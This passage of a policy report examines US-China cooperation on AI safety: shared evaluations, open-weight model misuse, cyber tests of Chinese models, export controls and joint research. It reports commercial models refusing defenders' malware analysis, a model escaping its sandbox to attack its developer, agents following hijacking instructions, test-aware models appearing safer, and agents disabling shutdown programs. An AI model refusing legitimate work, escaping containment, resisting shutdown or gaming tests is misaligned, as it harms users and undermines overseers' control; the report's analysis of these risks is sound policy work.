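| AI Security Institute (UK) | Severe risks and safeguards | By agreement | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Systemic risks | Can demand access | Can seek restriction or recall |

### Mutual recognition of test results

At the same WG9 meeting in March, Zhou Bowen proposed exploring international mutual recognition of evaluation results. Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts a test done in another country instead of repeating it. The United States and some 30 other countries already accept one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, though only up to a fairly low level of assurance. China is not a member.

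The two sides would first need common tests, with the same procedure as well as the same questions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice computer on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that the model failed. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Two honest, competent testers could therefore send their governments opposite results.

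Differences in vocabulary would also cause trouble. DigiChina's *Forum* explains that in Chinese policy, a "controllable" AI system may be one that obeys its operators, but the word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese certificate of controllability could therefore cover something different from what American regulators want to assess.

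Setting common thresholds would be at least as difficult. The NSA bases its threshold on cyber ability and keeps the benchmark classified, so a Chinese laboratory could not apply it. TC260 grades risk by a system's use, intelligence and scale. Version 2.0 of its framework had five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Under that scheme, one model could be low-risk in a translation app and high-risk in a power station, whereas the NSA would classify the model itself, whatever its use.

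Access to the models may be the hardest requirement for rivals to meet. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety, and the Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily see this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Beijing is suspicious of American laboratories that work closely with the security agencies. An American company would hesitate to give an unreleased model to a Chinese tester with links to the Ministry of Public Security, and a Chinese company would have similar doubts about a tester with links to the NSA.

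Each side also doubts the other's honesty. Under "technological hegemony", the last of her five dangers, Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports to smear foreign models. She may well have meant CAISI's critical evaluations of Chinese models, although she did not mention them. If the CAC regards American tests as propaganda, it is unlikely to accept them in place of its own.

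Mutual recognition would also bring less benefit than Zhou's proposal may suggest. It saves a company from passing the same compulsory test twice, but the United States has no compulsory test before release. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their products in China, so easier registration there would help them little. Recognition between China and the EU would be more useful, because Chinese developers want European customers and are subject to the AI Act. A European regulator could begin by accepting a qualified Chinese evaluator's work as evidence while still making its own decision.

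### What testers could exchange

Neither government has the capacity to test every frontier model for biological risks and loss of control before release. Weak testing for these risks in one country can harm the other, while poor testing of political content is a domestic matter.

A common format for safety reports would suit government testers as well as companies if it also recorded the number of attempts. Sharing the format would give a rival little help. The test tasks are more sensitive, because a set of difficult hacking problems with automatic scoring is also good training material for an agent. A government that shared one might improve a rival's cyberweapons.

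Each side can check the other's results much more easily for open-weight models than for unreleased closed ones. CAISI and CAICT could therefore start by testing the same open-weight model under agreed conditions and comparing their results, without either having to accept the other's conclusions. American officials, including CAISI's, have had little serious contact with China's AI safety experts, according to the Asia Society. If that changes, CAISI's staff would probably learn more from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab than from CnAISDA, which has no tests of its own.

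## Open-weight models and misuse by third parties

Government testers can download and study an open-weight model, but so can criminals and terrorists. After publishing the weights, the developer cannot recall them, keep its safeguards in place or see what anyone does with the model. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, but by the end of 2026 several had begun to delay releasing weights or hold back dangerous abilities.

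### What a developer gives up

Suppose a man asks a model on its developer's servers to help him attack a hospital's computers. The developer has trained the model to refuse, and guardrails check his questions and the model's answers. If he gets past both, the developer may still notice what he is doing, close his account and warn the hospital. The developer can then fix the weakness he exploited in its safeguards for every user at once.

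If someone who wants to misuse a model downloads its weights, the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can remove by altering the model. The developer never sees the person's questions, and releasing a safer version later doesn't help because the person can keep the old one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced models, concludes that neither existing regulations nor safeguards can contain the resulting risks.

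Some criminals still can't easily run the largest models. MiniMax's new M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters and needs about 1.35 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. No home computer has that much, so the man would probably have to rent a server, and its owner might notice him. But this protection weakens with time, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models.

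An attacker also needs the software around a model, which lets it run code and act on its own. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that much of the danger lies in this software. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, quotes her and others who want safety checks to cover the whole system. A company that only publishes weights doesn't control that software, unlike one that hosts its own agent.

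### Who benefits from open weights

Defenders need capable models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first turned to commercial American models to investigate the attack. Hall reports that these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Businesses like open weights because they are cheap and keep data private. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) names Airbnb and Pinterest among the American companies that use Chinese models, and puts total downloads above 10 billion. Xinhua also cites a Chinese forecasting model used by weather services in more than 40 countries, but they use it through the cloud,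 which a closed model would also allow.

China has its own reasons to favour open models. Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press in August 2026, notes that an open release draws the attention of investors and engineers to a start-up. Chinese companies also lack the chips to serve many customers while training their next models, so it helps them if customers run the models on their own machines. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, adds that open models spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

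American companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia, also release weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss was very popular when it came out in 2025. CAISI compared Hugging Face downloads in each model's first month and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also dismissed worries about Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips used to run these models, but its argument that open models keep the market competitive is still good.

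Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep capable models from criminals, who could get them elsewhere. This is a strong objection to limits that only one country adopts, but it is much weaker if China and the United States both adopt them, since almost all the leading open-weight models come from those two countries.

### American and Chinese tests

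CAISI usually compares Chinese models with American ones. It compared Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, among others, and found it weaker at cyber tasks and software engineering but better than earlier open-weight models. CAISI based its estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on nine benchmarks in five areas, on which the model performed about as well as GPT-5, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

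The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI tested how far the model could be misused for cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measured how far it got in exploiting each one. Another, "The Last Ones", simulated a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

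| | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average and scored 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3.

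The American models are clearly better at hacking, but they were tested with the safeguards used in their public versions switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model.

One success in ten attempts is only a rough measure, since the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Shanghai AI Lab and two partners built PACEbench, a benchmark with working defences, and none of the seven leading models they tested got past those defences. But they published that result in 2025, and models have improved a lot since. A joint test of newer models against defended networks would be more informative than either result.

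In November 2025, the state-affiliated CAICT published tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and found weak safeguards in most of them. It rated two models as high-risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that the models refused less than 40% of the time when users tried advanced methods to trick them. The study shows that concern about these models is not limited to the United States, but CAICT did not compare them with American models, so we cannot tell from its figures whether Chinese safeguards are worse.

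### The "Red Lines" report

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that a Chinese model able to run a cyberattack on its own threatens the United States even if an American model is better. He therefore objects to the habit of measuring Chinese models by how far they trail American ones. He assesses models from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and concludes that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

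Remler is right that a power company cannot use a lag of eight months to judge whether it is safe. An absolute measure is better for deciding how strong its defences must be, but comparisons like those in DeepSeek's risk policy are still useful for deciding whether to publish a new model's weights.

Remler's most striking figure is also relative. He reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI published that result in September 2025, nine months before *Red Lines* appeared, after comparing DeepSeek's R1-0528 with leading American models. CAISI measured how easily an outsider could hijack an honest user's agent, which is a different danger from a criminal getting help from his own copy of a model.

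Remler attributes the most significant risks to China's political system, because the Communist Party can make companies serve its intelligence agencies and censors. Cooperation with the Chinese government will not remove those risks. But Remler accepts that some risks, including misuse by third parties, come with any capable AI system that lacks adequate safeguards. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would also create the risk of misuse.

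He recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 it had published only three, all of them late. The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days, which still missed his target. But Moonshot had first offered the model through its own service, and the assessment came out four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. If developers left a few weeks between offering a model through their own service and releasing its weights, outside testers could warn them of a serious danger in time to hold back the weights.

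### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials had worried about open-weight models for some time. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of these models in the 2025 version of TC260's safety framework. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The ministries took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before they export a listed technology.

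Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's explanation, and Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, adds details from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The main provisions for models and agents are:

- **Banned:** technology for generating malicious code with AI; models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category; and agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.
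- **Restricted:** technology for finding software flaws with AI; models trained on "important data"; agents above a set level of performance; and large models that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable.
- **Outside the rules:** use of restricted models through websites, apps or a developer's servers; small versions on users' own devices; and technology that is already public.

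These rules probably won't end the release of China's best weights, because companies that open-source a restricted technology would get a nearly automatic licence. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the controls were "not the end of open weight". According to the account that Stan cites, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement, and gained the right to release open models. That left little time for a safety review.

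The ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, its spokesman warned that non-state groups could obtain tools for writing malicious code and endanger "the common security of humanity". But the same proposal covers 12 solar-power technologies, which suggests that commercial rivalry was also a motive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as a way to keep tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington.

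It is also unclear how the ban on malicious-code technology applies to a general-purpose model that can write such code. The weights of GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for cyber tasks at the time, were public within a week of the announcement. The controls would give Beijing a list of important releases and a legal means to stop one, but so far they look more like a way to monitor open releases than to prevent them.

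### Slower and partial releases

Companies have made changes that may matter more, such as Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Concordia's newsletter was already discussing the staged release on 10 September, and according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the weights were available to download by 22 October. A developer that first offers a model on its own servers can watch how people misuse it, and defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. This advantage lasts only until the weights come out.

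Concordia's newsletter reported on 29 October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's offensive cyber abilities, about three months after the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The timing is encouraging, but it does not show that the testers' report caused the change. The new limits cannot affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

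MiniMax and DeepSeek are delaying the release of their frontier models' weights, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*. In December, MiniMax also left some abilities out of M4's public version and will offer them only to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions.

MiniMax's own tests help to explain its caution. M4 broke published encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. It also combined flaws to escape its sandbox and attack the company's infrastructure, and MiniMax then strengthened its defences. This is the closest a Chinese developer has come to disclosing an escape like those that American companies reported in the summer.

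The companies may also have commercial reasons to hold back weights, since customers who can't download a model have to pay the developer to use it. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October, and its new investors will want revenue. If profit is the main motive, a company could start releasing weights again whenever that looked more profitable. But MiniMax's precautions are specific to dangerous abilities, which is hard to explain by a desire for revenue alone.

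American companies similarly give trusted partners early access to models with strong cyber abilities. On both sides, however, the trusted users are mostly from the company's own country. MiniMax's approved institutions are all Chinese, so restricting access in this way can reduce crime while giving one country's defenders, and perhaps its hackers, an advantage over the other's.

### Biological and chemical weapons

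Neither China nor the West would gain if a terrorist group learned how to make a biological weapon. An engineered disease could spread to both wherever it was released, and the attackers might be enemies of both. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's models to be safe.

Chinese experts have described the danger in much the same terms as Western ones. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, warns that models with their safeguards removed could make bioterrorism easier. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control said that risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses were becoming "increasingly prominent". China had recently co-hosted a workshop on the subject with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

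The white paper did not mention AI in its section on biology, and CAICT's safety report that month did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that Chinese officials have raised biological risks elsewhere. Despite this concern, the state has not yet done much public testing.

The newsletter suggests the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as another possible area of common ground. China and the United States both belong to it, but it has no system for checking compliance. President Trump and a senior State Department official have supported using AI to verify compliance, and Xiao wants stronger biological safeguards through the United Nations.

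Even here, cooperation may be difficult. American officials have questioned whether China complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, and Chinese officials have accused the United States of running secret military biology programs. Each government may suspect the other of using questions about terrorism to learn about its laboratories. Tests of a model's biological knowledge may also be hard to share, because they have to contain some sensitive information.

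### Cyberattacks

Ordinary computer crime also threatens both countries, but their governments hack each other as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers broke into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented results, which slowed the hackers down.

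China's foreign ministry responded that China opposes and cracks down on hacking. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for others to check its claims. Anthropic could see the activity on its own servers, which is better evidence than most outsiders have, but it is harder to tell who is behind an account than what the account is used for.

The hackers used a closed American model, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. But it did allow Anthropic to notice the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen the campaign.

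*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private Chinese fears of a closed American model that has strong cyber abilities and that China cannot use. American officials worry instead about Chinese models that anyone can download. Full openness would therefore ease Chinese officials' worries but make American officials' worries worse.

A government that suspects its rival of hacking will hesitate to share its best methods of finding software flaws, because the same methods help attackers. It may still share warnings about criminals. But investigators often cannot tell at first whether an intruder is a criminal or a spy, so a warning to the rival government may reach the people who ordered the attack.

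### Three possible joint measures

**Common thresholds for withholding weights.** The two governments could agree that no company should publish the weights of a model above some level of danger. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes that companies open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks are under control. The governments could start with a threshold based on computing power, since China's draft controls and California's SB 53 both use 10^26 operations. They could use that figure to identify models that deserve careful testing, but not to determine which are dangerous, because developers keep learning to do more with less computing power.

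A better limit would be based on what the model can do. For example, companies might withhold any model that substantially helps a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that reliably breaks into defended networks. The limit should not change when another developer releases a model, as DeepSeek's tiers do.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta have opposed restrictions on open weights, and Chinese officials have promised developing countries that China will keep sharing its models. Those countries could fairly object if the two leading powers decided between themselves which technology everyone else can have. Setting a high threshold for restrictions, so that they covered only a few models, would meet much of this objection. Even then, a company that withholds its weights may lose users to a competitor that releases them.

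Laboratories often buy custom-made DNA from suppliers, many of which check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include American and Chinese companies, has organised such checks for years, but membership is voluntary.

Screening by suppliers suits the problem of open-weight models particularly well because it does not rely on the model's developer. A terrorist may have an altered copy of a model that answers any question, but he still needs materials. The two countries could require every supplier to screen customers, so that a dishonest customer refused in one country could not order from the other.

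Some suppliers may object to the cost, and some customers may not want to reveal their research. Governments will not want to circulate a complete list of dangerous sequences. There is also a political obstacle, because the United States has put units of BGI, one of China's largest genetics companies, on a trade blacklist. Each country could still pass its own law to the same standard.

**Sharing threat information.** If a company closes a user's account because he seems to be planning a biological attack, he may try another company's model. The two governments could pass a warning to developers in both countries. It would need to describe his behaviour and perhaps identify him, but it would not need to explain how he got past the safeguards.

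Warnings about software flaws are much more sensitive. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials fear that state hackers use those reports. Remler wants the State Department to share information about Chinese AI in monthly meetings with allies but not China. Washington could hold those meetings and still warn Beijing about a terrorist.

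### Where agreement is most likely

Both China and the West have this problem. British and American testers found that safeguards did not stop a Chinese model from attempting cyberattacks, and CAICT also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. American developers likewise lose control over copies of their open-weight models. China also benefits directly when its own companies are careful, since a criminal in China can download their weights as easily as one abroad.

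A failure on one side can harm the other, because model weights can spread across borders within minutes and cannot be recalled. Chinese and Western governments' interests are closest on preventing biological and chemical misuse by non-state groups. They overlap less on cyberattacks, because each government may want its own agencies to have capabilities that it fears criminals could use.

Helping a rival with DNA screening or warning it about a suspected terrorist would do little to strengthen it. Detailed biological tests need much tighter control, so the two sides might tell each other only whether a model exceeded a limit agreed in advance. Advanced methods for finding software flaws are poor candidates for sharing, but both sides can benefit from published fixes.

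Outsiders can easily detect a broken promise to withhold weights, since they can see when a company publishes them and can then test the model. But by then copies will have spread, and no penalty can bring them back, so each side would want evidence before the release. A developer could provide some of it without handing over the weights, by giving outside testers a few weeks of access through its own service. Testers had this kind of access to Kimi K3 for several days.

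## Joint research on AI safety

Testers can warn a developer about a dangerous model only if researchers have worked out what to test for. According to Sheehan, even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. A discovery in Shanghai could therefore help a laboratory in San Francisco, and vice versa. Scientists can also work together before their governments agree on much. Joint research is difficult, though, because safety research sometimes also helps people build more powerful models.

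### What safety researchers lack

University researchers in China and the United States are short of computing power because many of the models they want to study are so large. Bucknall and colleagues note that some governments, including the American one, have started to offer academics public computing power. American limits on chip sales to China make the shortage worse there. Graylin and colleagues report that Huawei has designed a system to link up to 8,192 of its own chips. But universities will have to compete for such machines with companies that can make money from them.

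Closed models are another obstacle. American researchers can pay to use them but usually can't examine their weights, which they would need to study how a model reaches its answers. Researchers in China may not be able to use them at all, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their products there. Researchers in both countries can download DeepSeek's models, so Chinese open-weight models are the easiest subject for joint work, even if releasing them is dangerous.

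Chinese AI safety researchers outside universities and state laboratories seem to have the least money. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Nick Corvino, a writer for ChinaTalk, who argues that these researchers have "basically no money" because China has little philanthropy for them and few full-time jobs. Nobody has published a total for AI safety funding in China, so his claim is hard to check. Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research of every kind.

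Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. A Western foundation that wanted to pay three researchers in Beijing for a year would first have to find an institution willing to take responsibility for them.

### Chinese and joint publications

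Chinese safety research has grown quickly despite these shortages. In the spring of 2024, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier models and 11 key research groups. The 2026 edition of its report, *State of AI Safety in China*, released in July, counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

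The monthly count rose 58% in ten months, from 36 papers to 57, but each figure covers a single month, and a conference deadline can easily raise a month's count. The nearly fourfold increase since 2024 is more convincing. Even so, AI research of all kinds has expanded, so these figures don't show that safety has a larger share of Chinese researchers' attention. They also count short papers and major results equally.

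By 2024, the papers' subjects had begun to change. Concordia found more tests for power-seeking and for chemical or biological misuse, whereas earlier work had focused mostly on offensive or forbidden content. Chinese researchers did less to explain how frontier models work internally.

American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors and still held that position in 2022, the last year in the figures Bucknall and colleagues use. But Americans wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. Concordia's count of papers with a substantial Chinese contribution doesn't show how many also had Western authors. The share of joint papers could have risen or fallen since 2022, because there are now more Chinese safety researchers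 to work with but also more political reasons to avoid them.

Joint research can benefit both countries and still strengthen a rival. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there invented residual networks, a widely adopted way of building much deeper neural networks. Microsoft got excellent research from the laboratory, which also employed some of the people who built China's AI industry. Its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

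Academics already have to take some precautions, which may include checking a foreign colleague's name against sanctions lists, asking about military links, and finding out whether export controls cover the subject. These checks mostly concern the partner and the general field, so they do little to help a professor decide whether a joint project on testing AI agents is riskier than one on watermarks.

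### Which areas of research are safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues tried to fill that gap. They took the four ways in which cooperation can harm a country and rated four areas of safety research against each:

| Area | Advances dangerous abilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a partner chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
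| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

**Verification** means confirming a claim. If a developer says it trained a model with 10^25 computing operations, a good verification method lets the other side check this without learning how to train a better model. The same approach could confirm which data went into a model or whether a picture came from an AI generator. Verification still carries some risk, since two countries that build a checking system together might each try to hide a backdoor in it and later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

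**Protocols** are written procedures and standards, such as a definition of an AI incident, a template for safety frameworks, or rules for protecting a model's weights from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, because governments and companies use standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues consider such abuse the exception, but they give an example. Chinese companies promoted standards in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and China could then require foreign companies to follow them.

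**Infrastructure** covers shared software and computers. Sharing testing software like Britain's Inspect reveals very little, but sharing a large computer is more dangerous because a partner could use it to train something harmful. The countries could split the cost, as the United States and Russia do for the International Space Station, and each could watch how the other used the computer. Shared projects can also suffer ordinary delays. ITER, a fusion reactor project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, was nine years behind schedule by 2024.

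**Evaluations** can help make models more capable, even though a test doesn't itself change a model. To find the worst a model can do, a tester has to get its best performance out of it, and the methods for doing that are useful to everyone. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built this into their products. A good test of hacking ability also gives a rival a score to aim for. Tests for bias or false statements raise fewer of these problems.

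Verification and protocols get the best ratings because neither requires partners to discover how to make models more capable. But the researchers relied on their own judgement and deliberately rated only the risks of cooperation, so an area can score well because the partners learn nothing from each other. For example, two governments could agree on a template for safety frameworks without making any model safer.

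Verification should rank above protocols once benefits count, because it would produce something that neither country has. Rivals can't make a credible agreement about training large models if neither can check what the other is training. There is a Cold War precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two countries agree on how to check a limit on the size of tests, and the 1974 treaty that set the limit came into force in 1990. Comparable methods for AI were still immature in 2025, which is a reason to start the research before anyone needs the results.

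### Topics on which official documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for topics that both sides already cared about. Most of the 44 documents they studied came from governments. The 16 company documents were less balanced, since 13 were Chinese and the other three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers left out international declarations to find out what each side was telling its own public, which is sensible because diplomats often sign statements that their ministries ignore.

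They adapted their categories from a Georgetown University list, and two of them rated the agreement on each subject separately. "Strong" meant that nearly all the passages agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities. For remedies, the results were:

| Agreement | Remedies |
|---|---|
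| Strong | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and other interested groups |
| Moderate | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; safety evaluations; deliberate attempts to break a model |
| Weak | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The differences within the "moderate" row are at least as useful as the ratings. The American documents described outside audits as desirable because the auditor is independent, while an Alibaba paper described them as an option for companies that lacked the staff to test a model themselves. American companies worried about models that are too persuasive. The Chinese documents hardly mentioned this, although Chinese regulators have long watched for algorithms that can mobilise the public. Both sides wanted to protect model weights from theft.

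Official positions can also change within months. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of its standard for generative AI and removed them from a later draft, but its 2025 safety framework covered them again. An American negotiator who relied on either 2024 text alone would have misjudged Chinese policy.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend four kinds of discussion:

- The two governments should talk about testing for abilities that threaten national security, and about keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. They could try to agree on red lines.
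- Technical experts should work on standards for reliability and robustness in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and leave national security out of it.
- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that develops labels for the origin of pictures and videos, should bring in Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them.
- Unofficial dialogues should compare experience with newer ideas, such as thresholds based on computing power, registration of models, and the use of AI to test other AI.

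The first recommendation does not require countries to share their evaluations of weapons-related abilities, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as one of the more sensitive areas. Governments can agree to a protocol stating that no developer should release a model that helps a novice make nerve gas, while each country keeps its test questions secret.

These recommendations are reasonable, but agreement between documents is a weak guide to what is worth discussing, as Siddiqui and colleagues partly acknowledge. The two sides agreed strongly on consulting interested groups, which neither needs a foreign government's help to do. They agreed only weakly on disclosure, where a common format for safety reports could do a lot of good. The two papers are also not independent of each other, since Saad Siddiqui led or co-led both. He works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises one of the main unofficial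 dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists.

### When a safer rival is worth a stronger one

Some safety techniques will always make a rival's models more capable. Sheehan argues that this can be acceptable. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

Whether he is right depends on how much each percentage point matters to the country that shares. Suppose accidents and misuse involving Chinese models cost Americans $4 billion a year on average. A technique that prevents a quarter of the harm saves them $1 billion. Against this, Americans lose something whenever Chinese models improve, through lost sales and a harder military competition. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions, all of them invented:

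| | Yearly harm to Americans | Saved by the technique | Cost of each 1% gain in Chinese capability | Cost of a 2% gain | Net result for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cross-border harm | $4 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | $400 million | +$600 million |
| Same harm, fiercer competition | $4 billion | $1 billion | $800 million | $1.6 billion | −$600 million |
| Harm mostly stays in China | $100 million | $25 million | $200 million | $400 million | −$375 million |

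With Sheehan's percentages, sharing is worthwhile only if the yearly harm is more than eight times as bad as a 1% gain. That is plausible for a technique that stops agents from escaping onto the internet. It is much less likely for one that makes a Chinese companion chatbot less addictive, because nearly all the benefit would go to people in China. Americans might still want to share that technique out of kindness, but a security official would need another reason.

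The table also assumes that China uses its models as much as before. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that better "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster. If Chinese companies responded to the safer model by using it 20% more, the harm in the first row would fall only to $3.6 billion. The 2% gain in capability would exactly cancel that $400 million saving. If use grew by more than a third, the total harm would rise.

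China's researchers might also discover the technique themselves within a year. Sharing it would then make both the benefits and the drawbacks arrive sooner, so Americans would gain less from secrecy than it seems. RAND replies that a lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up.

In practice, nobody would know the two percentages before sharing. The measured safety gain depends on the test, and a model that recognises tests may look safer than it is. Small improvements in capability are even harder to measure. Suppose a technique reduces the rate at which an agent disables a shutdown program from 20% to 15%, a 25% improvement. A tester would need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the technique also raised the agent's score on a programming test from 50% to 51%, a 2% improvement, the tester would need about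 39,000 tasks for each version to have the same chance of detecting it, or fewer if both versions tried the same tasks.

Safety research may have its largest effects on capability only years later, when other people find new uses for it. RAND reports that research into how models work internally, which many people pursue for safety reasons, has inspired a few designs that are more efficient. Such designs would particularly help Chinese developers, who are short of chips.

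Negotiators can still roughly sort techniques by their effects on safety and capability. A procedure for reporting accidents probably has almost no effect on capability. A method for repairing faulty training tasks may improve safety and capability by similar amounts, so it fails Sheehan's test by a wide margin. For cases in between, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss general approaches to testing without the technical details.

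### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States shared the basic design of Permissive Action Links, a type of lock for nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. This is the best-known case of a government making a rival safer for its own benefit. RAND finds that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, although other circumstances tended to favour it. American specialists had dealt with their Soviet counterparts before but hardly knew their Chinese ones. American officials also feared that the locks would make Pakistan's leaders comfortable keeping weapons closer to launch, which could have increased the overall danger.

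RAND concludes that the United States should get to know Chinese AI safety experts now, even without a project in mind, in case it needs their cooperation later. With only three cases, it is hard to be sure that earlier contact made the difference, since the Soviet Union was also the only one of the three countries with an arsenal comparable to America's. Still, meetings cost little and need not reveal secrets, and a government can't build years of acquaintance in the middle of a crisis.

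The comparison with AI is imperfect. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The locks were also a finished invention, and American engineers could explain why they worked. AI researchers have only partial methods, many of which a determined user can defeat.

Ownership is different too. The Soviet government controlled every Soviet warhead and could order its engineers to fit the locks. But dozens of Chinese companies build capable AI models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

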